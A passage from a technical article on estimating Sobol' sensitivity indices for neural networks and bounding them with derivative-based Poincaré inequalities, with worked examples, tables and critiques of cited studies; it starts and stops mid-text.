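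$$\hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(B_j)-f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2, \qquad \hat S_{Ti} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(A_j)-f(C^{(i)}_j)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the output. Some works build the swapped matrix from $B$ instead, which exchanges $A$ and $B$ in the formulas.

A single row of the design for $x_2$ might look like this:

| Matrix | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output |
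|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $C^{(2)}$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Half the squared difference between $A$ and $C^{(2)}$ is 0.5, and between $B$ and $C^{(2)}$ it is 4.5. Over many rows, these quantities average 1 and 2. Dividing the averages by the variance, which is 2, gives 1/2 and 1. The total index is therefore 1/2 and the first-order index is 1 − 1 = 0, which are the correct values.

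The design takes $N(d+2)$ evaluations. With $N = 1{,}000$, the Merced network would need 70,000. Estimating the index of every pair as well raises the number to $N(2d+2)$, or 138,000. Costa and colleagues estimate that interactions of every order would take $2^dN$ evaluations.

### Choosing points and formulas

Most software uses quasi-random points instead of random ones. These follow a fixed sequence designed to fill the space evenly, and Sobol' also devised the most common such sequence. The points are uniform on a cube with $2d$ dimensions. Half of each point's coordinates go to $A$ and half to $B$, and each coordinate is then transformed to have the desired distribution. The estimates usually converge faster with quasi-random points, but Puy and colleagues mention evidence that ordinary random points can be more accurate for models with important high-order interactions.

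Jansen's formulas have many alternatives, and a comparison on a few test functions may favour one by accident. Puy and colleagues therefore compared eight estimators of the total index while randomly varying the test function (3 to 100 inputs), the budget (10 to 1,000 evaluations), the input distribution (eight choices) and the kind of sample point. Jansen's estimator was among the best both at ranking the inputs and at approximating the true values. The R package *sensobol* (2021) uses it by default for total indices, with a different formula for first-order ones. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses Jansen's formulas for both, citing their stability and low variance when a model is strongly nonlinear.

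### Sampling error and negative estimates

Estimates of small indices are often negative, although true indices can't be. For $x_2$ in the running example, 1,000 ordinary random rows give a standard error of about 0.04 for the total index and 0.08 for the first-order index. The true first-order index is 0, so an estimate of −0.08 would not be unusual.

Jansen's total index is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. It is exactly zero for an input that the network ignores, because swapping that input's column changes no outputs. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, confirmed this on a small network, treating its weights as the uncertain inputs. When they added a hidden unit that never switched on, the total indices of its three parameters were all zero.

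Sampling error can also make an input's estimated first-order index larger than its total index, which is impossible for the true values. In SALib's *Basics*, which evaluates a three-input test function 8,192 times, the second input has an estimated first-order index of 0.444 and an estimated total index of 0.442. One pair index is estimated at −0.0049, which the documentation attributes to computing error. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that the commonly used formulas do not guarantee a total index at least as large as the first-order one. Costa and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps all the indices non-negative and makes them sum to 1. It updates all the indices after each new pair of outputs, so it does not need to store the data.

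Confidence intervals show whether such discrepancies matter. By default, SALib resamples the rows 100 times, recomputes the indices each time and reports a 95 percent interval, all without evaluating the network again. The method treats the rows as independent draws, so the intervals are only a rough guide when the points are quasi-random. They also measure only sampling error, so a narrow interval does not mean that the network is accurate or that the input distribution is sensible.

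### The diabetes network and its unstated distribution

Miao and Matveev's study illustrates this last point. Their network estimates the probability that a patient has diabetes from eight inputs: number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, body mass index, a score for family history, and age. It has one hidden layer of ten ReLU units. After training on 500 patients, it correctly classified 82.5 percent of 200 other patients.

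Miao and Matveev estimated the indices with SALib, increasing the sample from 128 to 65,536 quasi-random points. They concluded that even a small network needs many points before the confidence intervals separate. If 65,536 is $N$, the largest analysis took about 1.2 million evaluations, because they also estimated pair indices. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices.

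They then trained the same architecture on only glucose, body mass index, age and insulin. Test accuracy averaged about 80 percent, compared with about 69 percent for a network trained on the other four inputs. With 200 test patients, the drop from 82.5 to 80 percent amounts to five people and could easily be due to chance. The 69 percent is poor, because about 65 percent of the patients in the dataset do not have diabetes, so always predicting "no diabetes" would do almost as well.

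This is reasonable evidence that the four leading inputs carry most of the useful information in the data. It is weaker evidence that the indices describe the original network correctly, because retraining produces a different function. Miao and Matveev also report only two of the 70 possible sets of four inputs out of eight, so another set might have done just as well.

Miao and Matveev do not state which input distribution they used. SALib requires a lower and an upper bound for each input and, according to its *Advanced Examples*, draws uniformly between them unless the user specifies another distribution. It also draws each input independently. Miao and Matveev probably accepted these defaults, in which case their indices describe a population quite unlike their patients.

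The five patient records they print illustrate the difference. Four of the patients have family-history scores between 0.167 and 0.672, and the fifth has a score of 2.288. If the lowest and highest of these scores set the bounds, about 76 percent of uniform draws would lie above 0.672. Three patients have an insulin value of 0, and one has a skin thickness of 0. A skin thickness of 0 is physically impossible and presumably marks a missing measurement. If the bounds include such zeros, part of the variance comes from values that no patient has. Independent draws would also produce implausible combinations, such as a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies.

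Uniform distributions can be appropriate. Palar and colleagues describe them as the usual choice in engineering design, where the inputs are options within a permitted range and have no natural frequencies. But some values of a patient's measurements are more common than others, so someone who wants to know which measurements account for the differences among a clinic's predictions needs a distribution that resembles its patients. The effect on this ranking is unknown, but it could be checked quickly, even with a million evaluations of the ten-unit network.

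The paper also describes the total index slightly wrongly, as 1 minus the share of variance left when $x_i$ is held at a fixed value. In the running example, holding $x_2$ at 2 leaves a variance of 5, which would make the total index 1 − 5/2 = −1.5. The correct formula subtracts the variance of the expected output given every input except $x_i$, divided by the total variance. SALib estimates the correct total index, so the mistake should not have affected the results.

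### Estimates from an existing sample

Pick-freeze sampling requires running the model on chosen inputs. This is easy with a trained network, but impossible with only records of past simulations or with a device whose inputs nobody can set. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) fits a machine-learning model to observational data, then estimates first-order indices from that model. Other methods, often called given-data estimators, estimate the indices directly from the sample.

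The simplest given-data estimator sorts the sample into bins by the value of $x_i$, computes the output variance within each bin, and averages these variances, weighting each bin by its number of points. The first-order index is the total variance minus this average, divided by the total variance. In the house-price model, the variance is 2,500 for inland prices and 22,500 for shore prices. Their average is 12,500, so location accounts for 10,000 of the total 22,500, or 44 percent. The same sample works for every input, so the number of evaluations does not grow with $d$. Costa and colleagues also list methods based on nearest neighbours. Two points that are adjacent when the sample is sorted by $x_i$ have nearly the same value of $x_i$, so they can replace a pick-freeze pair.

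The bins must be narrow enough that the expected output hardly changes within them. For $f = x^2$ with a standard normal $x$, two bins that meet at zero give an index of 0 instead of 1, because the average of $x^2$ is the same on both sides. But narrower bins contain fewer points, which makes the estimates noisier. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) found that the usual bins, which hold equal numbers of points, can produce a substantial error even with 50 bins and 100,000 points. With a normal input, the outermost of these bins are wide, and a squared term changes fastest there. Bins of equal width were more accurate in that test.

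Portone and colleagues applied the method to simulated analog networks, which compute with electric currents instead of digital arithmetic. The conductance of a memory device represents each weight, and programming it is imprecise. Greater precision takes more energy, so engineers want to know which weights most need to be precise. The uncertain quantities are therefore the weights, not features of the input images. Neither the hardware nor the simulator lets users set individual conductances exactly, which rules out pick-freeze sampling.

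The smaller network detects events in satellite images and has 10,696 weights. Portone and colleagues used 50,000 random sets of programming errors to estimate how much each weight contributes to the variance of the predicted brightness, averaged over 5,000 images. Sampling errors add up across so many indices. In a test function with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the positive estimates alone summed to 4.37, although the true sum was 0.35. True indices can't be negative, so they used the spread of the negative estimates to judge the noise and kept only indices more than four times as large as this spread, which left 209 weights. The ten largest indices summed to 0.52, and eight of the ten corresponding weights were in the first layer.

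The larger network sorts small photographs into ten classes and has 174,128 weights. Programming errors reduce its accuracy from 88.9 percent to about 68 percent on average. With 750,000 samples, 1,205 weights passed the threshold, 768 of them in a single layer. The indices of those 1,205 weights sum to only 0.28. Portone and colleagues expect substantial interactions to account for much of the remaining 0.72. That is plausible, but the 172,923 weights below the threshold could also account for it if their indices averaged about 0.000004, less than a tenth of the threshold. The threshold can discard a lot, since on their test function with 10,000 samples, the indices it kept summed to 0.15, while the true sum was 0.35.

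The method's main weakness is that it estimates only first-order indices. Given-data estimators for total indices exist, but Portone and colleagues consider them impractical so far because they require far more samples. In the running example, a first-order estimator would correctly return 0 for $x_2$ and $x_3$, leaving half the variance unexplained. In the analog networks, a large first-order index is still a good reason to program a weight more precisely, since the total index must be at least as large, but imprecision in a weight with a small first-order index may still be harmful. Portone and colleagues have not yet tested how much the output variance falls when the selected weights are programmed more precisely.

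### Polynomial chaos

Another way to use fewer model evaluations is to fit a surrogate whose Sobol' indices follow directly from its coefficients. Polynomial chaos uses polynomials that are orthogonal under the input distribution and have variance 1. For a standard normal input, the first two nonconstant ones are $x$ and $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and products of such polynomials represent interactions. Because the terms are orthogonal, the surrogate's variance is the sum of its squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The first-order index of $x_i$ is the share of the variance from terms containing only $x_i$, and the total index is the share from all terms containing it. The running example is already in this form, with a coefficient of 1 for both $x_1$ and $x_2x_3$, so its variance is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, half from each term.

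In *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) used the method on a network that detects defects in photographs of welds. They randomly varied one photograph's brightness, rotation and tilt 1,000 times and fitted a fourth-order polynomial to the classifier's log-odds. They used log-odds rather than probabilities because a polynomial can take values outside the range 0 to 1.

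| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.370 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three | 0.061 |

Adding up the rows that involve tilt gives tilt a total index of 0.69, nearly twice its first-order index. The shares describe only this photograph under the chosen ranges of change. Strictly, they are shares of the polynomial's variance, and the polynomial had a relative error of 0.057. In a second experiment, Bahr and colleagues took 100 real photographs of car emblems at different angles and light levels. The interaction between rotation and brightness was the largest component, at 0.40, and testing the two separately would have missed it.

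With three inputs, a polynomial of order four has only 35 coefficients, but the number grows quickly. For $d$ inputs and order $p$ it is

$$\frac{(d+p)!}{d!\,p!},$$

which gives 495 for the eight diabetes inputs and over a million for the 68 inputs of the Merced network. Polynomials also fit abrupt changes badly. If an output jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of a uniform input's range, the best polynomial of order four captures only 86 percent of its variance.

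Corona Guevara and Hu (2026), in *Structured Neural Chaos*, replace the fixed polynomials with small neural networks that learn the shape of each term, but keep the structure that makes the indices easy to compute. To limit the number of terms, they include none that involve more than two inputs. Such a surrogate could not represent the weld classifier's three-way interaction, which accounted for 6 percent of the variance.

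## The inequality that links squared derivatives to total Sobol' indices

The mean squared derivative $\nu_i$ comes from a network's slopes, and the total Sobol' index $S_{Ti}$ comes from its outputs. When the inputs are independent, an inequality connects them:

$$S_{Ti} \le \frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The factor $C_i$ depends only on the distribution of input $i$, not on the network. It is the distribution's Poincaré constant, the smallest number for which

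$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g(x_i)\big) \le C_i\,E\big[g'(x_i)^2\big]$$

holds for every smooth function $g$ of that one input. The idea is that a function with small slopes nearly everywhere cannot vary much. Sobol' and Kucherenko published the link in 2009 for inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, as Kucherenko recounts. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, worked out the best constants for many other distributions.

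### The proof in three steps

The proof starts from the decomposition behind the Sobol' indices. The terms that contain $x_i$ sum to a function $u_i$, and the remaining terms sum to $r$, so $f = r + u_i$. Since $r$ does not depend on $x_i$, $f$ and $u_i$ have the same derivative with respect to $x_i$. For $x_2$ in the running example, $r = x_1$ and $u_2 = x_2x_3$.

Next, hold all the other inputs fixed. This makes $u_i$ a function of $x_i$ alone, and its mean is zero because every term of the decomposition averages to zero over each of its inputs. The one-dimensional inequality then gives

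$$E\big[u_i^2 \mid x_{\sim i}\big] \le C_i\,E\big[(\partial_i f)^2 \mid x_{\sim i}\big].$$

If $x_3 = 3$ in the running example, $u_2$ is $3x_2$, and both sides equal 9.

The last step is to average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes the variance of all the terms containing $x_i$, which is $S_{Ti}\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$, and the right side becomes $C_i\nu_i$. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ completes the proof. Independence matters in the middle step because a single constant works for all values of the other inputs only if they do not affect the distribution of $x_i$.

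### The constants

The Poincaré constant is at least the variance of any trial function $g$ divided by its mean squared slope. For $g(x) = x$, this ratio is the variance of the input, so the constant is never smaller than that. For a normal input, no function has a larger ratio than a straight line, and the constant equals the variance $\sigma^2$. For a uniform input between 0 and 1, the function with the largest ratio is $\cos(\pi x)$, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, where it is furthest from its mean. Its variance is $1/2$ and its mean squared slope is $\pi^2/2$, so the constant is $1/\pi^2$.

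| Distribution of the input | Variance | Poincaré constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.083 | $1/\pi^2 \approx 0.101$ |
| Uniform on an interval of length $L$ | $0.083L^2$ | $L^2/\pi^2$ |
| Triangular on [−1, 1] | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| Exponential with rate $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^2$ | $4/\gamma^2$ |

For distributions whose constant has no formula, Roustant and colleagues compute it numerically, and the R package *sensitivity* includes their method. They also prove that truncating a distribution to a smaller interval never increases its constant, so $\sigma^2$ is still an upper bound for a normal input with its tails removed.

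The constant also solves the problem of units, because a change of unit that divides $\nu_i$ by a million multiplies $C_i$ by a million.

In the running example, every $C_i$ and every $\nu_i$ is 1 and the output variance is 2, so the bound is 1/2 for each input. These are exactly the total indices. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, give a condition under which the bound is exact. The function must have the form

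$$f = r(x_{\sim i}) + g(x_i)\,v(x_{\sim i}),$$

where $g$ is a worst-case function for the distribution of $x_i$. For normal inputs $g$ is a straight line, and the running example is linear in each input separately. If its inputs were instead uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which also gives them mean 0 and variance 1, the total indices would still be 1/2 but the bounds would be 0.61.

### How close the bound came for a river model

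Roustant and colleagues tested the bound on Mascaret, a flood simulator, applied to the river Vienne in France. The output is the water height, and the 37 inputs describe friction, the slope of the riverbed and the discharge. From 20,000 runs with derivatives, earlier work had already found bounds close to zero for 32 of the inputs. These are the results for the other five:

| Input | $\nu_i$ | Total index | Bound with an older constant | Bound with the best constant |
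|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel friction, section 11 | 0.0057 | 0.456 | – | 0.625 |
| Channel friction, section 12 | 0.00027 | 0.016 | – | 0.029 |
| Bed slope, section 11 | 0.109 | 0.293 | 1.844 | 0.288 |
| Bed slope, section 12 | 0.0066 | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| Discharge | 0.000036 | 0.239 | 1.504 | 0.235 |

Discharge has the smallest $\nu_i$ of the five inputs, so ranking by raw $\nu_i$ would put it last, but it accounts for about 24 percent of the variance. Its range is 300 units, compared with 6 for a slope, so a small derivative still allows a large total change in the output.

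The older constant comes from a general formula that works for many distributions but gives $2\pi$ instead of 1 for a standard normal. With it, the bound for the bed slope at section 12 is 0.116, too high to dismiss this input under the common threshold of 5 percent. The best constant lowers the bound to 0.017. Two of the bounds in the last column are slightly below the total indices, which cannot happen with the true values. Roustant and colleagues attribute this to sampling error.

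The bounds for slope and discharge are nearly exact because both inputs have truncated normal distributions and, presumably, almost linear effects. The friction coefficients are uniformly distributed. If their effect were linear, the bound at section 11 would be 0.55, but it is 0.625, which suggests some curvature.

### A small value proves something, a large one does not

If the bound for an input is 0.01, its total index is at most 0.01. This also limits the error from ignoring the input. According to a theorem that Kucherenko quotes, fixing an input at a value drawn at random from its distribution causes an average squared error of $2S_{Ti}$ times the output variance, which in this case is at most 2 percent of that variance.

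When several inputs are dropped together, the relevant bound is the sum of their individual bounds, because a group's total index is at most the sum of its members' total indices. A hundred inputs with bounds of 0.001 each might together account for 10 percent of the variance. The guarantee holds for the true $\nu_i$, and an estimate of it can be far too low if the sample misses a steep region.

A large $\nu_i$ carries no such guarantee. Take two independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, and let

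$$f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(20\pi x_2).$$

The second term is a ripple that goes up and down ten times without ever moving the output by more than 0.1.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance contributed | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | $2\pi^2 \approx 19.7$ |
| Upper bound on the total index | 1.15 | 22.6 |

Input $x_2$ ranks far above $x_1$ by derivatives but far below it by share of variance. The inequality holds for both inputs, but a bound above 1 is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. For $x_2$ the bound is 400 times the true index. The ripple has 20 half-waves, so its slopes are 20 times as steep as those of a single half-wave of the same height, and squaring them multiplies the bound by $20^2$.

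A finer ripple makes the mismatch worse. The term $0.001\sin(2000\pi x_2)$ has the same mean squared derivative, 19.7, but contributes only 0.0006 percent of the variance. So no constant can reverse the inequality to give a lower bound on the total index from $\nu_i$ alone.

The mean squared derivative ignores the signs of the slopes and where they occur. Suppose we make every slope of the original ripple positive. The values of $\nu_i$ stay at 1 and 19.7, but the term now climbs steadily by a total of 4, and $x_2$ accounts for about 94 percent of the variance instead of 6. An exact formula must take account of how the slopes are arranged. Lamboni (2019), in *Integral equalities and inequalities*, derives one, which for a single uniform input is

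$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 f'(x)\,f'(x')\,\big(\min(x,x') - xx'\big)\,dx\,dx'.$$

It multiplies the slopes at two different points, so the rises and falls of a ripple largely cancel.

### Gaps in the data

A small $\nu_i$ is evidence of unimportance only if the Poincaré constant is finite. Roustant and colleagues give an example where it is infinite. Let $x$ be uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and let $f$ be 0 on the first, 1 on the second and rise smoothly between them. The derivative is zero at every value $x$ can take, so $\nu = 0$. But the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x$ accounts for all of its variance.

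Real data often have such gaps. In the two-input house-price model, size $a$ is either 0 or 1. A network trained on those houses could replace $a$ with $3a^2 - 2a^3$, which equals $a$ at 0 and 1 but has zero slope at both. Every prediction would be the same, so size would keep its total index of 0.56, but its $\nu$ would drop from 50,000 to 0.

A few data points in the gap make the constant finite but very large. Suppose 0.1 percent of the values in the previous example lie between 1 and 2, spread evenly. A function that rises in a straight line across the gap has a variance of about 0.25 and a mean squared slope of 0.001, so the constant is at least 250. Roustant and colleagues also cite a general rule that gives an upper bound. If the most common values on an interval are at most $k$ times as frequent as the least common, the constant is at most $k$ times that of a uniform input on the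 same interval. The constant for a uniform input from 0 to 3 is 0.91, so the constant in this example is at most about 456.

Clusters are a particular concern with classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be flat within a class and steep between classes. If few examples lie between the classes, averaging derivatives over the dataset can give a small $\nu_i$ to the inputs that separate them. A histogram of each input will reveal gaps like the one above, but it can miss clusters that separate only when several inputs are combined. For an input with few distinct values, comparing the network's outputs at those values is safer.

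$C_i$ and $\nu_i$ must refer to the same distribution, so using the constant of a smooth distribution does not solve the problem if the derivatives come only from clustered data. One can draw new points that fill the gap, but the result then describes a population that includes houses of intermediate size.

### Kinks are harmless, jumps are not

The inequality requires that integrating the derivative recovers the changes in the function. ReLU networks meet this condition because their output is continuous and piecewise linear. Their slopes jump at kinks, but adding up slope times distance still gives the correct change. The value that software assigns to the slope at a kink does not affect the average over a continuous distribution.

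A hard threshold violates the condition. If the output is 0 below $x = 0.5$ and 1 above it, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Automatic differentiation would return $\nu = 0$ for an input that completely determines the output. The same happens with predicted labels, decision trees and networks whose units are either on or off.

Replacing the jump with a steep sigmoid makes the inequality hold again, but the bound is too loose to be useful. For a uniform input, the single sigmoid unit with slope parameter 1,000 has $\nu \approx 167$, which gives a bound of about 68 on a total index of 1. Doubling the slope parameter roughly doubles the bound but leaves the total index unchanged.

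Continuity alone does not guarantee the inequality. Roustant and colleagues mention the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lamboni's remark that derivative formulas still work for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere is therefore slightly too broad. This exception does not matter in practice for networks with ordinary activation functions, because their slopes are bounded on any bounded range of inputs, which rules out behavior like the Cantor function's.

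### Changing the variable changes the derivative

Replacing an input with an increasing function of it leaves the Sobol' indices unchanged but can alter $\nu_i$ drastically. Any normal input is a transformed uniform one: $x_1 = \Phi^{-1}(u_1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $u_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1. In the running example, the derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $1/\varphi(x_1)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This gives

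$$\nu = \int_0^1 \frac{du}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(u))^2} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{\varphi(t)} = \infty.$$

The bound was exactly 1/2 and is now infinite, although the model and the cases it describes are the same. It is infinite because a tiny change in $u_1$ near the ends of the unit interval moves $x_1$ a long way.

This can happen by accident, because sampling programs often start from points in a unit cube. If the derivatives include the transformation to the desired distribution, they are taken with respect to the cube's coordinates. The analyst should differentiate with respect to the original inputs. Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions*, likewise advise against converting inputs to uniform ones before fitting a surrogate, because the conversion makes even a linear model strongly nonlinear.

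### Weighted inequalities

A well-chosen change of variable can also tighten the bound. Its effect is to multiply the squared derivative by a weight that depends on the input's value:

$$S_{Ti} \le \frac{C_{i,w}}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\,E\big[w(x_i)\,(\partial_i f)^2\big].$$

For a uniform input between 0 and 1, the weight $w(x) = x(1-x)/2$ gives the inequality a constant of 1 and makes the bound exact for linear effects. The weight is smaller near the ends of the range, where a slope separates only a small fraction of cases from the rest. The table shows how many times too large the bound is for various effects of a uniform input.

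| Effect of the input | Without a weight | With weight $x(1-x)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1.22 | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| $x^5$ | 4.46 | 1.80 |
| $\sin(20\pi x)$ | 400 | 329 |

The weight helps with steady effects but hardly at all with ripples. In the example with $x_1$ and the ripple, it lowers the bound for $x_1$ from 1.15 to 0.94, which is exact, and the bound for $x_2$ from 22.6 to 18.6, which is still too large to be useful.

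Heredia and colleagues show how to build a weight for any suitable increasing or decreasing function $g$ with mean zero. If the input has density $\rho$ on an interval ending at $b$, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{\int_x^b g(t)\,\rho(t)\,dt}{\rho(x)\,g'(x)}.$$

The weighted inequality has a constant of 1, and the bound is exact when the input's effect has the shape of $g$. For $x^2$ with a uniform input, the formula gives the weight $(1-x^2)/6$, which removes the remaining error of 13 percent. In practice the effect's shape is unknown, so Heredia and colleagues estimate it from a small sample and build the weight from the estimate. A poor estimate loosens the bound, but the bound still holds.

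The method was tested with 150 samples on a product of five functions, each containing a fourth power. The first input has a total index of 0.64 and an unweighted bound of about 2.1, and only the weight estimated from the data gave a useful limit. On a simplified flood model with eight inputs, the estimated weights and the weights for linear effects both gave tight bounds for nearly all the important inputs. The exception was dyke height, whose effect on maintenance cost falls and then rises. The construction requires an effect that only rises or only falls, so a rough increasing curve had to be used instead, and the bound was poor.

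A heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal one, has no finite Poincaré constant, so inputs that follow one need a weight to have a bound. One example is the Pareto distribution, a common model for large incomes, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Heredia and colleagues prove that the weight $x^2$ works for it, with constant $4/\alpha^2$. The result follows from a change of variable, because the logarithm of a Pareto input has an exponential distribution with rate $\alpha$, whose Poincaré constant is $4/\alpha^2$, and the derivative with respect to the logarithm is $x$ times the original derivative.

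A weight can also make the bound worse. Lamboni proposes the weight $F(1-F)/(2\rho^2)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function. For a uniform input this is the same $x(1-x)/2$ as before. For a standard normal input, it grows so quickly in the tails that the bound is infinite even for $f = x$, where the unweighted bound is exact. Using this weight is equivalent to mapping the input to a uniform one and then applying the uniform weight, which doesn't shrink fast enough near the endpoints to offset the growth in the squared derivative caused by the mapping.

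*On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the bounds to blocks of inputs that depend on one another, provided that the blocks are independent.

### Lower bounds

Derivatives can also show that an input is important, if the analyst keeps their signs. For a normal input with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, Kucherenko gives a limit on both sides:

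$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\big(E[\partial_i f]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \le S_{Ti} \le \frac{\sigma_i^2\,E\big[(\partial_i f)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The lower limit uses the squared mean of the derivative and the upper limit uses its mean square, so the distance between them is proportional to the variance of the derivative. The two limits are equal if the derivative is the same everywhere, as it is for $x_1$ in the running example, where both are 1/2. For $x_2$ the derivative averages zero, so the lower limit is 0, while the upper limit is 1/2.

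The lower limit also applies to the first-order index. For a normal input, the covariance between $x_i$ and the output equals $\sigma_i^2E[\partial_i f]$, and only the part of the output that depends on $x_i$ alone contributes to this covariance. If the mean of $x_3$ in the running example is 1 instead of 0, the limits for $x_2$ are 1/3 and 2/3, which equal its first-order and total indices.

For other distributions, *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (2019) proposed lower bounds from an expansion similar to polynomial chaos. The building blocks are the worst-case function of the Poincaré inequality and its faster-varying relatives. For a uniform input they are $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(2\pi x)$ and so on. Each term contributes a nonnegative amount to the variance, so leaving terms out gives a lower bound. The first term alone gives

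$$S_i \ge \frac{2}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}\Big(E\big[\partial_i f\,\sin(\pi x_i)\big]\Big)^2.$$

In the example with the ripple, this gives 0.93 for $x_1$, close to its true index of 0.94, but only 0.0002 for $x_2$. Because there are only two inputs, the total index of $x_2$ is one minus the first-order index of $x_1$, so it can be at most 0.07. The derivatives with respect to $x_1$ thus show that $x_2$ has little influence, which the derivatives with respect to $x_2$ did not show. The same subtraction works with more inputs, but it gives a small limit only if the first-order indices of the other inputs sum to nearly 1.

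Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, these building blocks are the only orthogonal ones whose derivatives are also orthogonal. An analyst can therefore estimate each term from outputs or from derivatives. Derivatives give the more accurate estimate when they vary less than the output does, as they did in a five-input test by Heredia and colleagues. For a rippled function, outputs would probably give the more accurate estimate. With either method, the lower bounds hold only for exact averages. The formulas square an estimate, which turns random error into a positive amount, so a small sample can produce an apparent positive lower bound for an input that has no effect. Heredia and colleagues therefore treat their truncated sums as approximations.

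### Interactions and crossed derivatives

The total index includes interactions but does not show which inputs interact. For that, one can average the square of a mixed second derivative, called a crossed derivative:

$$\nu_{ij} = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2\right].$$

Applying the Poincaré inequality once for $x_i$ and once for $x_j$ shows that the terms containing both inputs together account for at most $C_iC_j\nu_{ij}/\mathrm{Var}(f)$ of the variance. In the running example, $\nu_{23} = 1$, so the bound is 1/2, which equals the interaction's share. The other two crossed derivatives are zero everywhere, so $x_1$ does not interact with $x_2$ or $x_3$.

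Because there are two constants, the errors multiply. The bound on the interaction is $1.22^2 \approx 1.48$ times too large for the product of two uniform inputs, and 160,000 times for a product of two ripples like the one above. Lamboni warns that bounds on interactions in particular can be too high to be useful.

For ReLU networks, automatic differentiation gives no valid bound on interactions from crossed derivatives. The first derivatives of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ jump from 0 to 1 when $x_1+x_2$ crosses zero, so the crossed derivative is zero wherever it exists, and automatic differentiation would give $\nu_{12} = 0$. With standard normal inputs, however, about 15 percent of the variance comes from the interaction. The bound on total indices still holds for ReLU networks because their output is continuous, but the bound on interactions needs first derivatives without jumps.

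Outputs avoid the difficulty. Draw two values for each of the two inputs, $x_i, x_i'$ and $x_j, x_j'$, keep the remaining inputs fixed at a random point, and compute

$$f(x_i,x_j) - f(x_i',x_j) - f(x_i,x_j') + f(x_i',x_j').$$

Any effect that involves only one of the two inputs cancels in this combination. A quarter of the combination's average square exactly equals the variance of all the terms containing both inputs, for both ReLU networks and hard thresholds. In the running example, the combination for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is $(x_2-x_2')(x_3-x_3')$. Its average square is 4, and a quarter of that is 1, the variance of the interaction.

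## Why derivatives suffer more than variance shares when the network is imperfect

Sensitivity measures computed from a surrogate describe the original system only as well as the surrogate's accuracy allows, which Palar and colleagues count among the drawbacks of surrogates. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) distinguishes the sampling error in a Sobol' index estimated this way from the error caused by replacing the system with a surrogate. Running the surrogate more often reduces only the sampling error.

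That second error can affect derivatives much more than Sobol' indices. If a network's outputs are close to the system's on average, its Sobol' indices must be close too, but its derivatives can be wrong by any amount.

### Why small output errors protect the indices

Let $f$ be the system's true function and $\hat f$ the network. The variance that input $i$ explains alone is $V_i(f) = \mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_i])$. Conditional expectations add up, so

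$$E[\hat f \mid x_i] = E[f \mid x_i] + E[\hat f - f \mid x_i].$$

Adding one random quantity to another changes its standard deviation by at most the standard deviation of what was added. Therefore

$$\Big|\sqrt{V_i(\hat f)} - \sqrt{V_i(f)}\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{V_i(\hat f - f)} \;\le\; \sqrt{E\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big]}.$$

The last step holds because conditional expectation is a projection. It keeps some terms of the decomposition of $\hat f - f$ and drops the rest, so it cannot increase the variance. The same argument covers total indices, with a projection that keeps every term containing $x_i$.

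Differentiation is not a projection. It multiplies a wave by its frequency, so a tiny error can have an enormous slope. Suppose the true function is $x_1$, the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the fitted network is

$$\hat f = x_1 + 0.02\sin(40\pi x_2).$$

The root-mean-square error is 0.014, and the network reproduces 99.8 percent of the variance ($R^2 \approx 0.998$).

| | True function | Network |
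|---|---|---|
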